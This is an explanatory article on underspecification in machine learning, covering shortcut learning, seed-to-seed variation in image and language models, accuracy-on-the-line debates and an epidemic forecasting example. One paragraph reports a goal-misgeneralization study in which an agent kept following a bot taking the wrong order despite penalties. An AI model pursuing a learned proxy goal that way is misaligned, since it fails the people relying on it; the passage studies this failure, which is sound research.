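# Underspecified training objectives and the adaptation of pretrained models at test time

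## What it means for training to leave behaviour undetermined

Underspecification in machine learning means that many different models satisfy the training objective and the held-out test equally well. These models give nearly the same answers on inputs like the training data but may give quite different answers on other inputs. A developer who releases one of them therefore chooses how the system will behave in situations that no test covered, usually without noticing. The problem affects image classifiers, language models and reward models, which score a chatbot's responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. One way to handle it is to adapt the finished model at the point of use, with a few examples of what its users want.

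### Training, testing and use

A model is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and returns an output, such as a label or the next word. Most current models are neural networks, which are layers of simple connected units. Their behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections, called weights. To train a model, the developer supplies examples and a training objective, which is a formula that scores the model's outputs on those examples. An algorithm then changes the weights step by step to improve the score. For a classifier, the objective is usually the average loss, where the loss is a penalty for a wrong or low-confidence answer. The risk is the expected loss over everything the data source could produce, not just the training examples.

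Large general-purpose models go through more than one round of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a sequence in which developers first pretrain a base model on an enormous and varied collection of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months, and then refine it. One refinement technique, fine-tuning, continues the training on a narrower dataset, such as a large set of radiological images. Each round has its own data and objective, and each can leave some of the model's behaviour undetermined.

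A network with enough weights can memorise its training examples, so a low loss on them is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones. Developers therefore set aside a random part of the data before training and measure the model's accuracy on it afterwards. This held-out accuracy estimates how well the model performs on unseen examples from the same distribution, meaning examples sampled from the same source in the same way. It does not guarantee any level of accuracy under distribution shift, when the data the model is used on differs from the training data.

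Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, show the gap with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. All three work equally well on held-out pictures with the same layout, so testing on those pictures cannot show which rule the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the location rule. Moving the shapes is a simple stress test, an evaluation designed to check behaviour that held-out accuracy does not measure.

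### The near-optimal set

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, apply the word to the whole training procedure: a procedure is underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar risk. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, put the same idea as a set. Take a class F of functions, a training distribution P and a small tolerance ε. Then

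F_ε = { f in F : risk of f on P ≤ ε }.

This is the near-optimal set. When ε is small, its members make almost identical predictions on data from P, so more data from P, including held-out data, gives almost no reason to prefer one to another.

The definition needs two adjustments in practice. If the labels are noisy, even the best possible function makes errors, and a fixed small ε would leave the set empty. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) therefore counts every model whose measured error is within ε of the error of a satisfactory reference model, and lets the application determine the size of ε. The second adjustment is to restrict F to functions the training procedure could return, because a class of neural networks contains many functions that no actual training run would find.

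Statisticians knew of this situation long before the current wave of deep learning. Leo Breiman named it the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, and D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, treats it as a central challenge for modern machine learning. The size of the set depends partly on noise. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) cites proofs, for specific cases, that noisy processes tend to produce datasets for which many models are about equally accurate.

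A large set of models that satisfy the training objective equally well is harmless if they differ only on inputs that never come up. It becomes a problem when they differ on the target distribution, meaning the users, tasks or inputs that the model has to serve. If the developer does not choose among them, a detail of the training procedure determines which one results. For this reason, *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a paper on financial time series, describes the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) as an implicit prior.

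### Cows, camels and one label

The standard illustration is based on a real failure reported in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). A commercial image tagger labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow".

Now simplify. Suppose every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand. Two rules fit perfectly.

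| Picture | Animal rule | Background rule | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | cow | cow | yes |
| Camel on sand | camel | camel | yes |
| Cow on sand | cow | camel | no |
| Camel on grass | camel | cow | no |

A million more pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand would not determine whether a classifier should go by the animal or the background, since both rules give the same labels. Lee and colleagues observe that the label of one cow in the desert is enough to decide between them. That label is valuable because the two rules disagree about the picture.

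Real datasets are rarely so clean. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) builds a synthetic version in which the background matches the animal in 95 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the environment. A rule that uses only the background is then wrong in 1 to 5 per cent of cases, and whether it belongs to the near-optimal set depends on the choice of ε. Even when a better rule exists, a model may not learn it. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied tasks so easy that one would expect a trained model to succeed without misleading cues such as the background. The model still relied on them, which they traced to skews that the cues create in the training data.

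It is harder to say how much backgrounds contribute to errors in practice. Beery and colleagues also trained a classifier on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. Its error rate was 19 per cent at the camera locations in its training data and 41 per cent at new ones. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered these rates to 8 and 20 per cent, but the error still more than doubled at new locations, so backgrounds are probably not the only cause. Newer models still rely on misleading associations. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 of them in models that handle both images and text, including one that leads a model to classify a person near a lake as wet.

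### Structural conflict and wrong objectives

A model can also fail in use because of a structural conflict, which needs a different remedy. In underspecification, the near-optimal set contains a good model, but nothing in the procedure selects it. In a structural conflict, the training data reward the wrong feature, so no good model is in the set. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a skin lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous, and their judgement may have rested on information missing from the photograph. The most accurate predictor on such data has to use the ink, but in a clinic where the classifier is meant to help with diagnosis, doctors have not yet marked the lesions.

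Chest X-rays offer a case that looks similar. Many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it, and a classifier can end up detecting drains. Lee and colleagues treat this as underspecification. Whether it qualifies depends on whether a rule based on the lung alone could score about as well as one that also uses the drain, and many medical datasets are probably borderline.

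Retraining can help show which failure a model has. Under a structural conflict, two identically trained models should show the same defect, whereas D'Amour and colleagues found that models with equal held-out accuracy often diverge. Divergence is good evidence of underspecification, but agreement may only mean that every run shares the same bias towards the easy rule. Outputs can also agree when prompts leave out requirements, which researchers also call underspecification. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), coding models wrote ten programs per incomplete task description, and on one benchmark all ten behaved alike for between 50 and 73 per cent of the tasks.

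The remaining failure is a wrongly chosen objective. A developer who wants a news service to inform its readers, but trains it to maximise clicks, will be disappointed even by a model that meets the objective perfectly. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, contrast this with an agent whose objective was right. The agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, but it trained alongside an expert bot that did so, and following the bot earned the same reward. The researchers then swapped in a bot that took a wrong order, and the agent followed it despite repeated penalties. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a single system can both have an imperfect objective and generalise badly from it.

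### A worked example: forecasting an epidemic

Underspecification does not require a neural network. D'Amour and colleagues demonstrate it with the textbook model of an epidemic, which has two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D, the average number of days that person stays infectious. The population consists of susceptible, infected and recovered people. If s is the susceptible share and i the infected share, infections change at the rate

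di/dt = β·s·i − i/D.

Early in the outbreak nearly everyone is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts can therefore be used to estimate this difference, but not β and D separately. Suppose infections grow at 0.25 a day, doubling about every three days. That rate fits both an illness with β = 0.35 that lasts ten days (0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25) and one with β = 0.75 that lasts two days (0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25). When one person in a thousand has caught the disease, the two growth rates differ by 0.0004 a day, far too little to see in real case counts.

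The peaks are another matter. Let R = β × D, the number of people whom one case infects when everyone is susceptible. Infections stop growing when β·s = 1/D, that is, when the susceptible share has fallen to 1/R. Dividing the model's equation for the susceptible by its equation for the recovered shows that the recovered share at that moment is (ln R)/R. Whoever is neither susceptible nor recovered is infected, so the infected share at the peak is

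1 − (1 + ln R)/R,

the form that *Dynamics of Multi-stage Infections on Networks* also gives.

| Days infectious (D) | β | Early growth per day | R | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 3.5 | 36% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 6% |

All three rows, and every pair between them, belong to the near-optimal set for the early data. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulations, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting algorithm happened to start.

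Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023) found in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* that going from 10 observations to 40 before the peak added little information about β or R. Information from outside the case counts, such as a clinical study of how long patients stay infectious, helps more. *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number* derives R = 1 + growth rate × D, where D is the length of the infectious period. If D is ten days and the growth rate is 0.25 per day, R is 3.5. This calculation still depends on the chosen class of models. In the numerical results of *Dynamics of Multi-stage Infections on Networks*, splitting the infectious period into more stages without changing its average length raises the peak.

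A messier case arose in England in December 2021, when the Omicron variant of the coronavirus arrived. According to *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1* (Keeling and Dyson, 2024), early data clearly showed that Omicron was outgrowing the previous variant, but were not enough to reliably determine its severity or the time between one infection and the next. One model's central projections for peak hospital admissions ranged from 1,500 to 25,000 a day, partly because they assumed different government restrictions. Which projection proved right depended largely on how cautiously people behaved.

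### Specifying more, or deciding later

A developer who suspects underspecification can try to shrink the near-optimal set before training ends by collecting pictures of cows in deserts, choosing a network design that rules out a location rule, or imposing a fact from the field, as epidemiologists do with the infectious period. This produces a single model that the developer can stress-test before release, but it is hard to know in advance which differences will matter. Sometimes no single answer exists, because users want incompatible things. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) argues that any finite set of instructions or examples leaves a task incompletely specified.

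Their alternative is to keep several candidates and decide later, using information from the target distribution. The candidates form an ensemble, a set of predictors trained on the same task whose outputs are combined. To save computation, they can share one large network and differ only in small output networks on top, called heads. Ensembles are usually uniform, meaning that all members have equal weight, so their separate errors tend to cancel. But with one animal rule and one background rule, equal weights produce a tie on the cow in the desert. Lee, Williams and colleagues instead use an adaptation set, as few as one to five labelled examples from the target distribution, and shift weight towards the heads that predict those examples best. This is a form of test-time adaptation, which means using information from the target distribution to change a pretrained model's predictions after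 training.

Deciding later requires someone to supply labels, and it means the developer releases a system whose final behaviour no one has yet tested. It does little to resolve a structural conflict, since candidates chosen for their low training loss will all use the surgical ink. It also depends on coverage, the extent to which some weighting of the members can reproduce the desired behaviour. If every head relies on the background, the label on the desert cow will reveal the mistake, but there will be no better head to switch to.

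## Why identical training runs behave differently on new data

Training a neural network usually starts from small random weights and presents the examples in a random order. A number called the random seed determines both. Two runs with the same code, data and settings but different seeds end with different weights. If the data determined how the model behaves, both runs would still learn much the same function. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues tested this by retraining a range of models with little or nothing changed but the seed. The models are now old, but much of the later debate is about how far the results generalise.

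### Retraining as an experiment

D'Amour and colleagues trained many copies of one model and confirmed that their held-out accuracy was nearly equal, so all of them could be counted in the near-optimal set. They then stress-tested the copies. A stratified test splits the ordinary test set into groups, such as patients with different skin types, and compares accuracy between them. A shifted test uses inputs from a different distribution, such as blurred photographs or images from an unfamiliar camera. In a contrastive test, the researcher changes one detail of an input, such as replacing "a man" with "a woman", and checks whether the output changes when it should not.

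A spread of results on such a test can have uninteresting causes, so the researchers ran two further checks. First, they used the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated, to check whether held-out accuracy predicted the stress-test result. If accuracy did predict the result, the copies were not really equivalent, and a stricter tolerance would have told them apart. Second, they checked whether the copies differed systematically, because equally good models will get different scores by luck on a small test set.

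Published error bars usually cover only the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated its fine-tuning runs with different seeds and found that the variation between runs was roughly twice as large as that uncertainty.

### Photographs, patients and pronouns

The clearest results come from image classification. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a bigger classifier pretrained on a separate collection of about 300 million images. The shifted tests were ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, and sets of ImageNet pictures with artificial corruptions at the highest intensity. The table gives the average accuracy of the copies and the standard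 deviation in percentage points.

| Test | ResNet-50 average | ResNet-50 spread | BiT average | BiT spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held out | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

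A ResNet-50 one standard deviation above the average recognises about 22 per cent of the pixelated pictures, compared with about 17 per cent for one a standard deviation below. Held-out accuracy does not usefully predict accuracy on the corrupted pictures, as every confidence interval for the correlation between the two included zero. The link was somewhat stronger on ObjectNet, where the rank correlation was 0.22 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for BiT.

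The average accuracy in the ObjectNet row doesn't show how often two copies of a model disagree on individual pictures. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different labels to 16 per cent of the ImageNet pictures and 51 per cent of the ObjectNet ones. Part of that increase is unavoidable, since models that are wrong three times out of four can be wrong in many different ways. BiT copies disagreed less, on 6 per cent of the ImageNet pictures and 25 per cent of the ObjectNet ones.

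The medical evidence is more limited. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs varied more on a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from that camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard set. A test that accounted for this difference gave a p-value of 0.007, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap. Two of the copies also assigned well-matched probabilities of disease on the four familiar cameras but clearly different ones on the fifth.

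Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier seemed to vary more within some skin types than overall. To see whether small group sizes explained this, D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels and measured the variation again. One of the four groups they tested had a p-value of 0.03; the others had 0.29, 0.42 and 0.54. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower among the four would be about 11 per cent, so the result is worth following up but is weak evidence. The researchers describe it as exploratory.

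Researchers trained models to predict kidney injury from hospital records. Doctors order extra blood tests, at unusual hours, for patients who worry them, so a model can use the timing of a test to predict risk even though timing has little to do with the kidneys. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed unrelated blood tests, performance fell and varied more between models. These changes also reversed some decisions by two models that differed only in random seed, and the reversals were mostly for different patients and times. A version trained without any timestamps did equally well on held-out data, so this cue was unnecessary for held-out accuracy, unlike the surgical ink in the skin lesion example.

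For text, the researchers pretrained five copies of BERT, a language model from 2018, and fine-tuned each of them 20 times. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. The stress test measured, for many professions, whether a model rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". The researchers correlated these differences in similarity with the share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across copies, while agreement with human similarity ratings, the usual measure of success, stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. In a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, while accuracy stayed between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent. A developer could have had an accurate model with much weaker stereotypes.

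Copies fine-tuned from the same pretrained network behaved similarly, especially on the pronoun task. Pretraining had partly determined how they would behave on new data, and anyone who builds on a published network inherits that effect.

The problem also arises without neural networks or random seeds. A polygenic risk score is a weighted sum of genetic variants that predicts a trait, in this case the pressure inside the eye. Neighbouring variants are usually inherited together, so the analyst picks one to represent each cluster, and the data give little reason to prefer any choice. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores with different representatives. All performed about equally well on British participants in a large health study, but their performance varied far more on non-British participants. The rank correlation between the scores' performance in the two groups was 0.135, so choosing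 the best score for one population was little better than choosing at random for the other. The standard method of picking representatives had a slight advantage in the British data and none outside it.

### How equal risk allows unequal weaknesses

D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a simplified network in which the effect can be worked out mathematically. This random-feature model computes

f(x) = θ · σ(Wx).

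The input x is a list of d numbers. The matrix W turns it into N numbers, the random features, and σ sets the negative ones to zero. W keeps its random starting values, and training adjusts only θ, the weights that combine the features into a prediction. The model is overparameterised when N exceeds the number of training examples, n. Many choices of θ then fit all the examples exactly, and the usual training method, starting from θ = 0, finds the smallest of them. For a given set of training data, W is the only source of randomness.

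The analysis lets d, N and n grow together in fixed proportions. In that limit, two networks with independently drawn matrices W have indistinguishable risk, but their predictions are almost as unrelated as is possible at that level of risk. The researchers then added the same small vector to every test input, chosen to raise the risk of one network. This roughly tripled that network's risk but hardly changed the risk of a network with a different W.

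The geometry of high dimensions gives a rough idea of why. Each network has directions in which a small change of input increases its error fastest, and these depend on W. Two directions drawn at random in d dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 1/√d. In the researchers' simulations d was 80, which gives 0.11. If a shift along the first network's worst direction affects the second only in proportion to that cosine, the squared error it adds is about 1 per cent as large. (Real networks trained on the same examples will share some weaknesses, so this overstates their independence.)

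The proof shows that networks with equal risk can differ in robustness. But the researchers chose the shift after seeing the network's weights, whereas the shift caused by a new hospital or camera is not chosen that way. Experiments are needed to determine how often ordinary shifts fall along one network's weak direction but not another's.

### Simplicity bias

When more than one rule fits the training data, the training method can still produce the same rule every time. Simplicity bias, for example, is the tendency of training to favor the rule that is easiest to learn, whatever the seed. A tiny classifier shows how this differs from chance variation.

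Suppose the classifier receives two numbers, multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂, and answers "cow" if the sum is positive and "camel" if it is negative. The first number describes the animal's shape and is +1 for cows and −1 for camels. The second describes the background and is +s for grass and −s for sand. As before, the training data show cows only on grass and camels only on sand. Because the two numbers then always appear in the ratio 1 to s, every training step changes the weights in that ratio. After training, w₁ = a + c and w₂ = b + s·c, where a and b are the random starting values and c grows as training goes on. For a cow on sand, whose inputs are 1 and −s, the sum is

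(a − s·b) + c·(1 − s²).

If s = 1, the second part is zero, so the starting values alone determine the answer, and some runs output "cow" while others output "camel". If s = 3, the second part is −8c, which soon outweighs any small starting values, and every run outputs "camel".

Here "easy" means that one input has larger numbers. For real networks the explanation is more complicated. Nagarajan and colleagues studied linear classifiers and found two mechanisms. The geometric mechanism is that a classifier can need smaller weights to follow the misleading cue and memorise the few exceptions than to rely on the correct feature throughout, and training favours small weights. The statistical mechanism is that the classifier learns the cue early in training because it is so common, and takes a very long time to unlearn it. A post on the forum LessWrong, *measuring spurious correlations with feature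 strength*, proposes a score for how strongly a classifier tends to use a feature, and reports that classifiers usually follow the stronger of two competing features. The score depends on the classification method, so how easy a feature is depends on the method as well as the feature.

With s = 3, fifty retrained copies would therefore agree perfectly and all be wrong about cows on sand. This is why D'Amour and colleagues treat their results as a conservative indicator of underspecification. Changing the network design may not reveal much more, because different designs often share the same bias. For the same reason, an ensemble whose members differ only in their seeds can miss other solutions that fit the training data, so some researchers train the members to disagree.

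### Accuracy on the line

The main objection to this is that held-out accuracy predicts accuracy very well under many real shifts. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted data against its held-out accuracy. They used a probit scale, which stretches the ends so that a rise from 98 to 99 per cent covers more distance than a rise from 50 to 51. On many datasets the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

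The line relating held-out accuracy to shifted accuracy accounted for 99.6% of the variation (R² = 0.996) among 219 ImageNet models tested on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. R² was 0.984 for satellite pictures from later years, scored on the region where each model did worst. Accuracy was usually lower on the shifted data than on the held-out data, but the line predicted the drop. Changing the size of the model, the length of training or the amount of data moved models along the line. Where this holds, a developer can pick the model with the best held-out accuracy and expect it to be the best on shifted data too.

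The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. A plot of thousands of models covers a wide range of quality. If shifted accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 points across the models, and the scatter around the line is 1.5 points, R² is 1 − (1.5/15)² = 0.99. Retrained copies of a single model all sit at about the same place on the line, so a developer choosing between them still faces the full 1.5 points of scatter and can't tell which copy will do better on shifted data. In D'Amour and colleagues' data, the spread was small enough to be consistent with a tight line on ObjectNet, but not on pixelated pictures.

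Miller and colleagues also offer a theory of the line, which uses the same geometry as the random-feature analysis. Let the inputs of the two classes be clouds of points centred on μ and −μ, each with spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / σ|θ|), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let the shift move the centre to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and multiply the spread by γ. Putting these into the formula gives

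probit of shifted accuracy = (α/γ) × probit of held-out accuracy + (β/γσ) × cosine of the angle between θ and Δ.

The first term is a straight line, and the second is the deviation from it. When Δ is unrelated to θ, the cosine is around 1/√d, which is close to zero in high dimensions. If an adversary who knows θ chooses Δ, the cosine can be as large as 1, and the linear relationship no longer holds.

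The effect of a real shift therefore depends heavily on whether it resembles a random direction or one chosen to target the features that models rely on. A shift can target those features without anyone intending it. For example, if simplicity bias has led most models to rely on the background, a change of background will affect all of those models.

### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also found cases where held-out accuracy poorly predicted accuracy on new data. In the most striking case, Camelyon17, models look for tumours in tissue slides from a hospital absent from training. Models with 95 per cent held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, so random seeds explain only part of it. Held-out accuracy was also a poor predictor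 when random noise was added to small photographs, with an R² of 0.44. When the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93, as their theory predicts.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports cases where models with better held-out accuracy have worse accuracy on shifted data. The researchers took ten networks pretrained for Camelyon17 with different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten seeds and between one and ten passes through the data. In nearly every network, more passes raised held-out accuracy a little and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. The decline was much clearer in a second set of models, which were trained to differ from one another. The pattern is easy to miss. When the researchers pooled the ten networks and kept only the models with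 ten passes, held-out accuracy was equal across models while accuracy on shifted data varied widely.

Teney and colleagues read the possible patterns as follows.

| Shifted accuracy plotted against held-out accuracy | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Rising line | mild shift |
| Vertical band, or no clear trend | underspecification |
| Flat and low | shift too severe for any model |
| Falling line | the objective rewards features that mislead after the shift |

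The last row is what the previous section called a structural conflict, and it changes the advice on choosing a checkpoint. Under pure underspecification, a developer can have a robust model without giving up any held-out accuracy. When the line falls, the checkpoint with the best held-out accuracy is a worse choice for the target distribution. Teney and colleagues found falling patterns, to varying degrees, on four of five further datasets. However, their normally trained Camelyon17 models covered only a narrow range of held-out accuracy, and some of the trends are visible only in enlarged plots.

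Wrong labels can also make accuracy on shifted data fall as held-out accuracy rises. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) consider a classifier trained until it fits every example, including the mislabelled ones. It cannot do this with the relevant features alone, so it gives small weights to many irrelevant ones. These weights do little harm on held-out data, but their effects add up when a shift moves many of the irrelevant features in an unfavourable direction. More training data can then reduce accuracy on shifted data, because at a fixed rate of labelling errors it adds more mislabelled examples to memorise. In their simulations, held-out accuracy rose with the size of the dataset while shifted accuracy fell.

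Experiments with more than 400 models confirmed the inverse relation between accuracy on the two distributions. The models were trained on satellite images with label noise added at a probability of 0.5, an extreme rate. Among models that had not memorised all the noise, for instance because training stopped early, the two accuracies were again positively correlated, though less strongly than with clean labels.

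The most direct reply to the objection is that a rising line may be an average over opposite trends. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard shifted test sets for subsets on which models with higher held-out accuracy do worse. On chest X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system, the correlation between held-out and shifted accuracy was 0.86 across all 71,433 images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 (77 per cent). Average accuracy can rise even when accuracy falls on most images. If moving to a better model lowers accuracy by 1 point on 77 per cent of the images and raises it by 10 points on the rest, the average rises by about 1.5 points.

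These subsets made up about half of a set of online comments and a quarter of the wildlife pictures from Beery and colleagues' camera traps, but only 6 per cent of a set of sketches. In the wildlife subset, animals were more often partly hidden or photographed in infrared.

Salaudeen and colleagues found the subsets with one group of models and tested them on another, to check that the negative correlations were not just a result of searching through thousands of images. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the negative correlations. The subsets still come from a search for the worst case, and no hospital will see exactly that mixture of patients. The X-ray subset is also hard to describe in medical terms: one category of lung-lining condition appeared in 68 per cent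 of it, compared with 61 per cent of the full set. A positive correlation therefore does not rule out widespread reliance on misleading cues, but a developer cannot tell from these results which patients to worry about.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that popular benchmarks are misspecified, and that they show the line because their shifts leave the misleading cues largely intact. In *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen gives a condition for the strong positive trend to disappear, namely that the shift reverses the misleading correlation or makes it much noisier. A cow on sand meets that condition, but a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the old one does not.

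Held-out accuracy is a good basis for choosing between models of very different quality when the new data contain misleading cues similar to those in the old data. It doesn't reliably distinguish models of similar quality, and it can favor the worse model when the cues change.

### Whether scale and pretraining reduce the variation

Larger models with more pretraining usually do better on shifted data. It is less clear whether retrained copies also become more alike. BiT, with far more pretraining than ResNet-50, varied less on pixelated pictures (0.8 points against 2.4) but more on pictures with changed contrast (1.9 against 0.8) and on ObjectNet. The contrast result somewhat overstates BiT's relative variation, because ResNet-50 averaged only 9 per cent on that test and had little room to vary. However, all 30 BiT copies started from the same pretrained network, so BiT's figures leave out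 any variation from pretraining.

Pretraining also has uneven effects on the linear relationship between held-out and shifted accuracy. On wildlife camera images, Miller and colleagues found a tighter fit for models pretrained on ImageNet (R² of 0.88) than for models trained from scratch (0.54), but on Camelyon17 the same pretraining did not strengthen the correlation. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers under gradually increasing disturbances, confirms that larger models lose less accuracy. Their higher held-out accuracy accounts for this. Among models of one family with the same held-out accuracy, those with more parameters tended to have slightly lower shifted accuracy (partial correlation of −0.36).

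The best recent evidence on large models comes from Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*. They fine-tuned language models with up to 32 billion parameters to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using at most 128 examples, and tested them on seven other datasets for the same task. Their largest OPT model, with 30 billion parameters, scored 96.1 per cent on held-out data, with a spread of only 0.1 points over three runs. On the closest shifted dataset it scored 86.0 per cent, with a spread of 3.9 points. Their smallest OPT model, with 2.7 billion parameters, had spreads of 0.2 and 3.1 points. Three runs are too few to measure a spread precisely, and we should expect some instability with so few training examples, but nothing here suggests that scale has removed the problem. Models that generate text show a similar contrast between a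 stable training loss and unstable benchmark scores. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss differed between seeds by only about 0.008, while in *Physics of Language Models* (2025), the scores of models with 1.3 billion parameters varied greatly on many benchmarks.

Boglioni and colleagues also asked whether a model that does unexpectedly well on one shifted dataset, given its held-out accuracy, does unexpectedly well on others. The relation was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, depending on the model and the pair of datasets, and larger models were no more consistent. D'Amour and colleagues had similarly found that BERT's results on most pairs of stress tests for this task were only weakly related. A developer therefore cannot rely on one stress test to predict the results of the others. The OPT model that scored 86.0 per cent on one shifted dataset scored 49.7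 per cent on another, where guessing would give 50.

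## How language models generalise from ambiguous training

A language model learns to predict text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Its loss on each prediction is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If P is the true distribution of the text and Q is the model's, the average loss is

entropy of P + KL(P‖Q).

The entropy measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can reduce it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero only if they match. Next-token prediction therefore has a single best solution for all text that the source could produce, whereas two rules can tell the cows from the camels perfectly. But no real model reaches that solution, and models can fall short of it by the same amount in many different ways.

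### Continuing a pattern or doing the task

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts that two rules fit equally well. One prompt lists the solved problems 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3, and ends with 68 − 60 unsolved. A model will output 4 if it adds one to the previous answer and 8 if it does the arithmetic. Ordinary text is full of numbered lists and repeated phrases, so continuing a pattern is often the right prediction.

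Text in which the two rules conflict is rare, so it has little effect on the average loss. Suppose it accounts for one token in a million. If a model that follows the wrong rule has an extra loss of 5 on each of these tokens, its average loss rises by 0.000005. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the loss differs between seeds by about 0.008, which is more than a thousand times as much. A developer who looks only at the loss could not tell which rule the model follows.

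### Fifty pretraining runs

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) tested how much pretraining depends on chance. They trained five small language models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, nine more times each, making 50 runs including the originals. Runs of the same model size used the same code, settings and collection of 300 billion tokens, and differed only in the random seed.

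Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests hardly depended on the seed, except in two of the largest models, where training loss jumped suddenly and accuracy then dropped. The models' internal activity also encoded similar linguistic information, such as parts of speech, across seeds.

Individual answers were less consistent. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and found values of about 0.5 at the end of training. On a test with four equally common answers, two copies would agree on 25 per cent of the questions by chance, so a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on about 62 per cent, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. As with the image classifiers, some of this disagreement is between different wrong answers. Measures of gender bias also varied a lot, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute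 this to unreliable benchmarks, so it is unclear from their runs whether stereotypes vary as much as they did in the BERT experiments.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that five copies of each size gave to every possible next token. The KL divergence between copies went through four phases:

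| Training steps | Difference between copies | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | roughly constant | almost nothing; all tokens are about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | falls sharply | how common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | rises sharply | how to use the preceding text |
| after 2,000 | falls slowly in larger models | how to use longer contexts and examples in the prompt |

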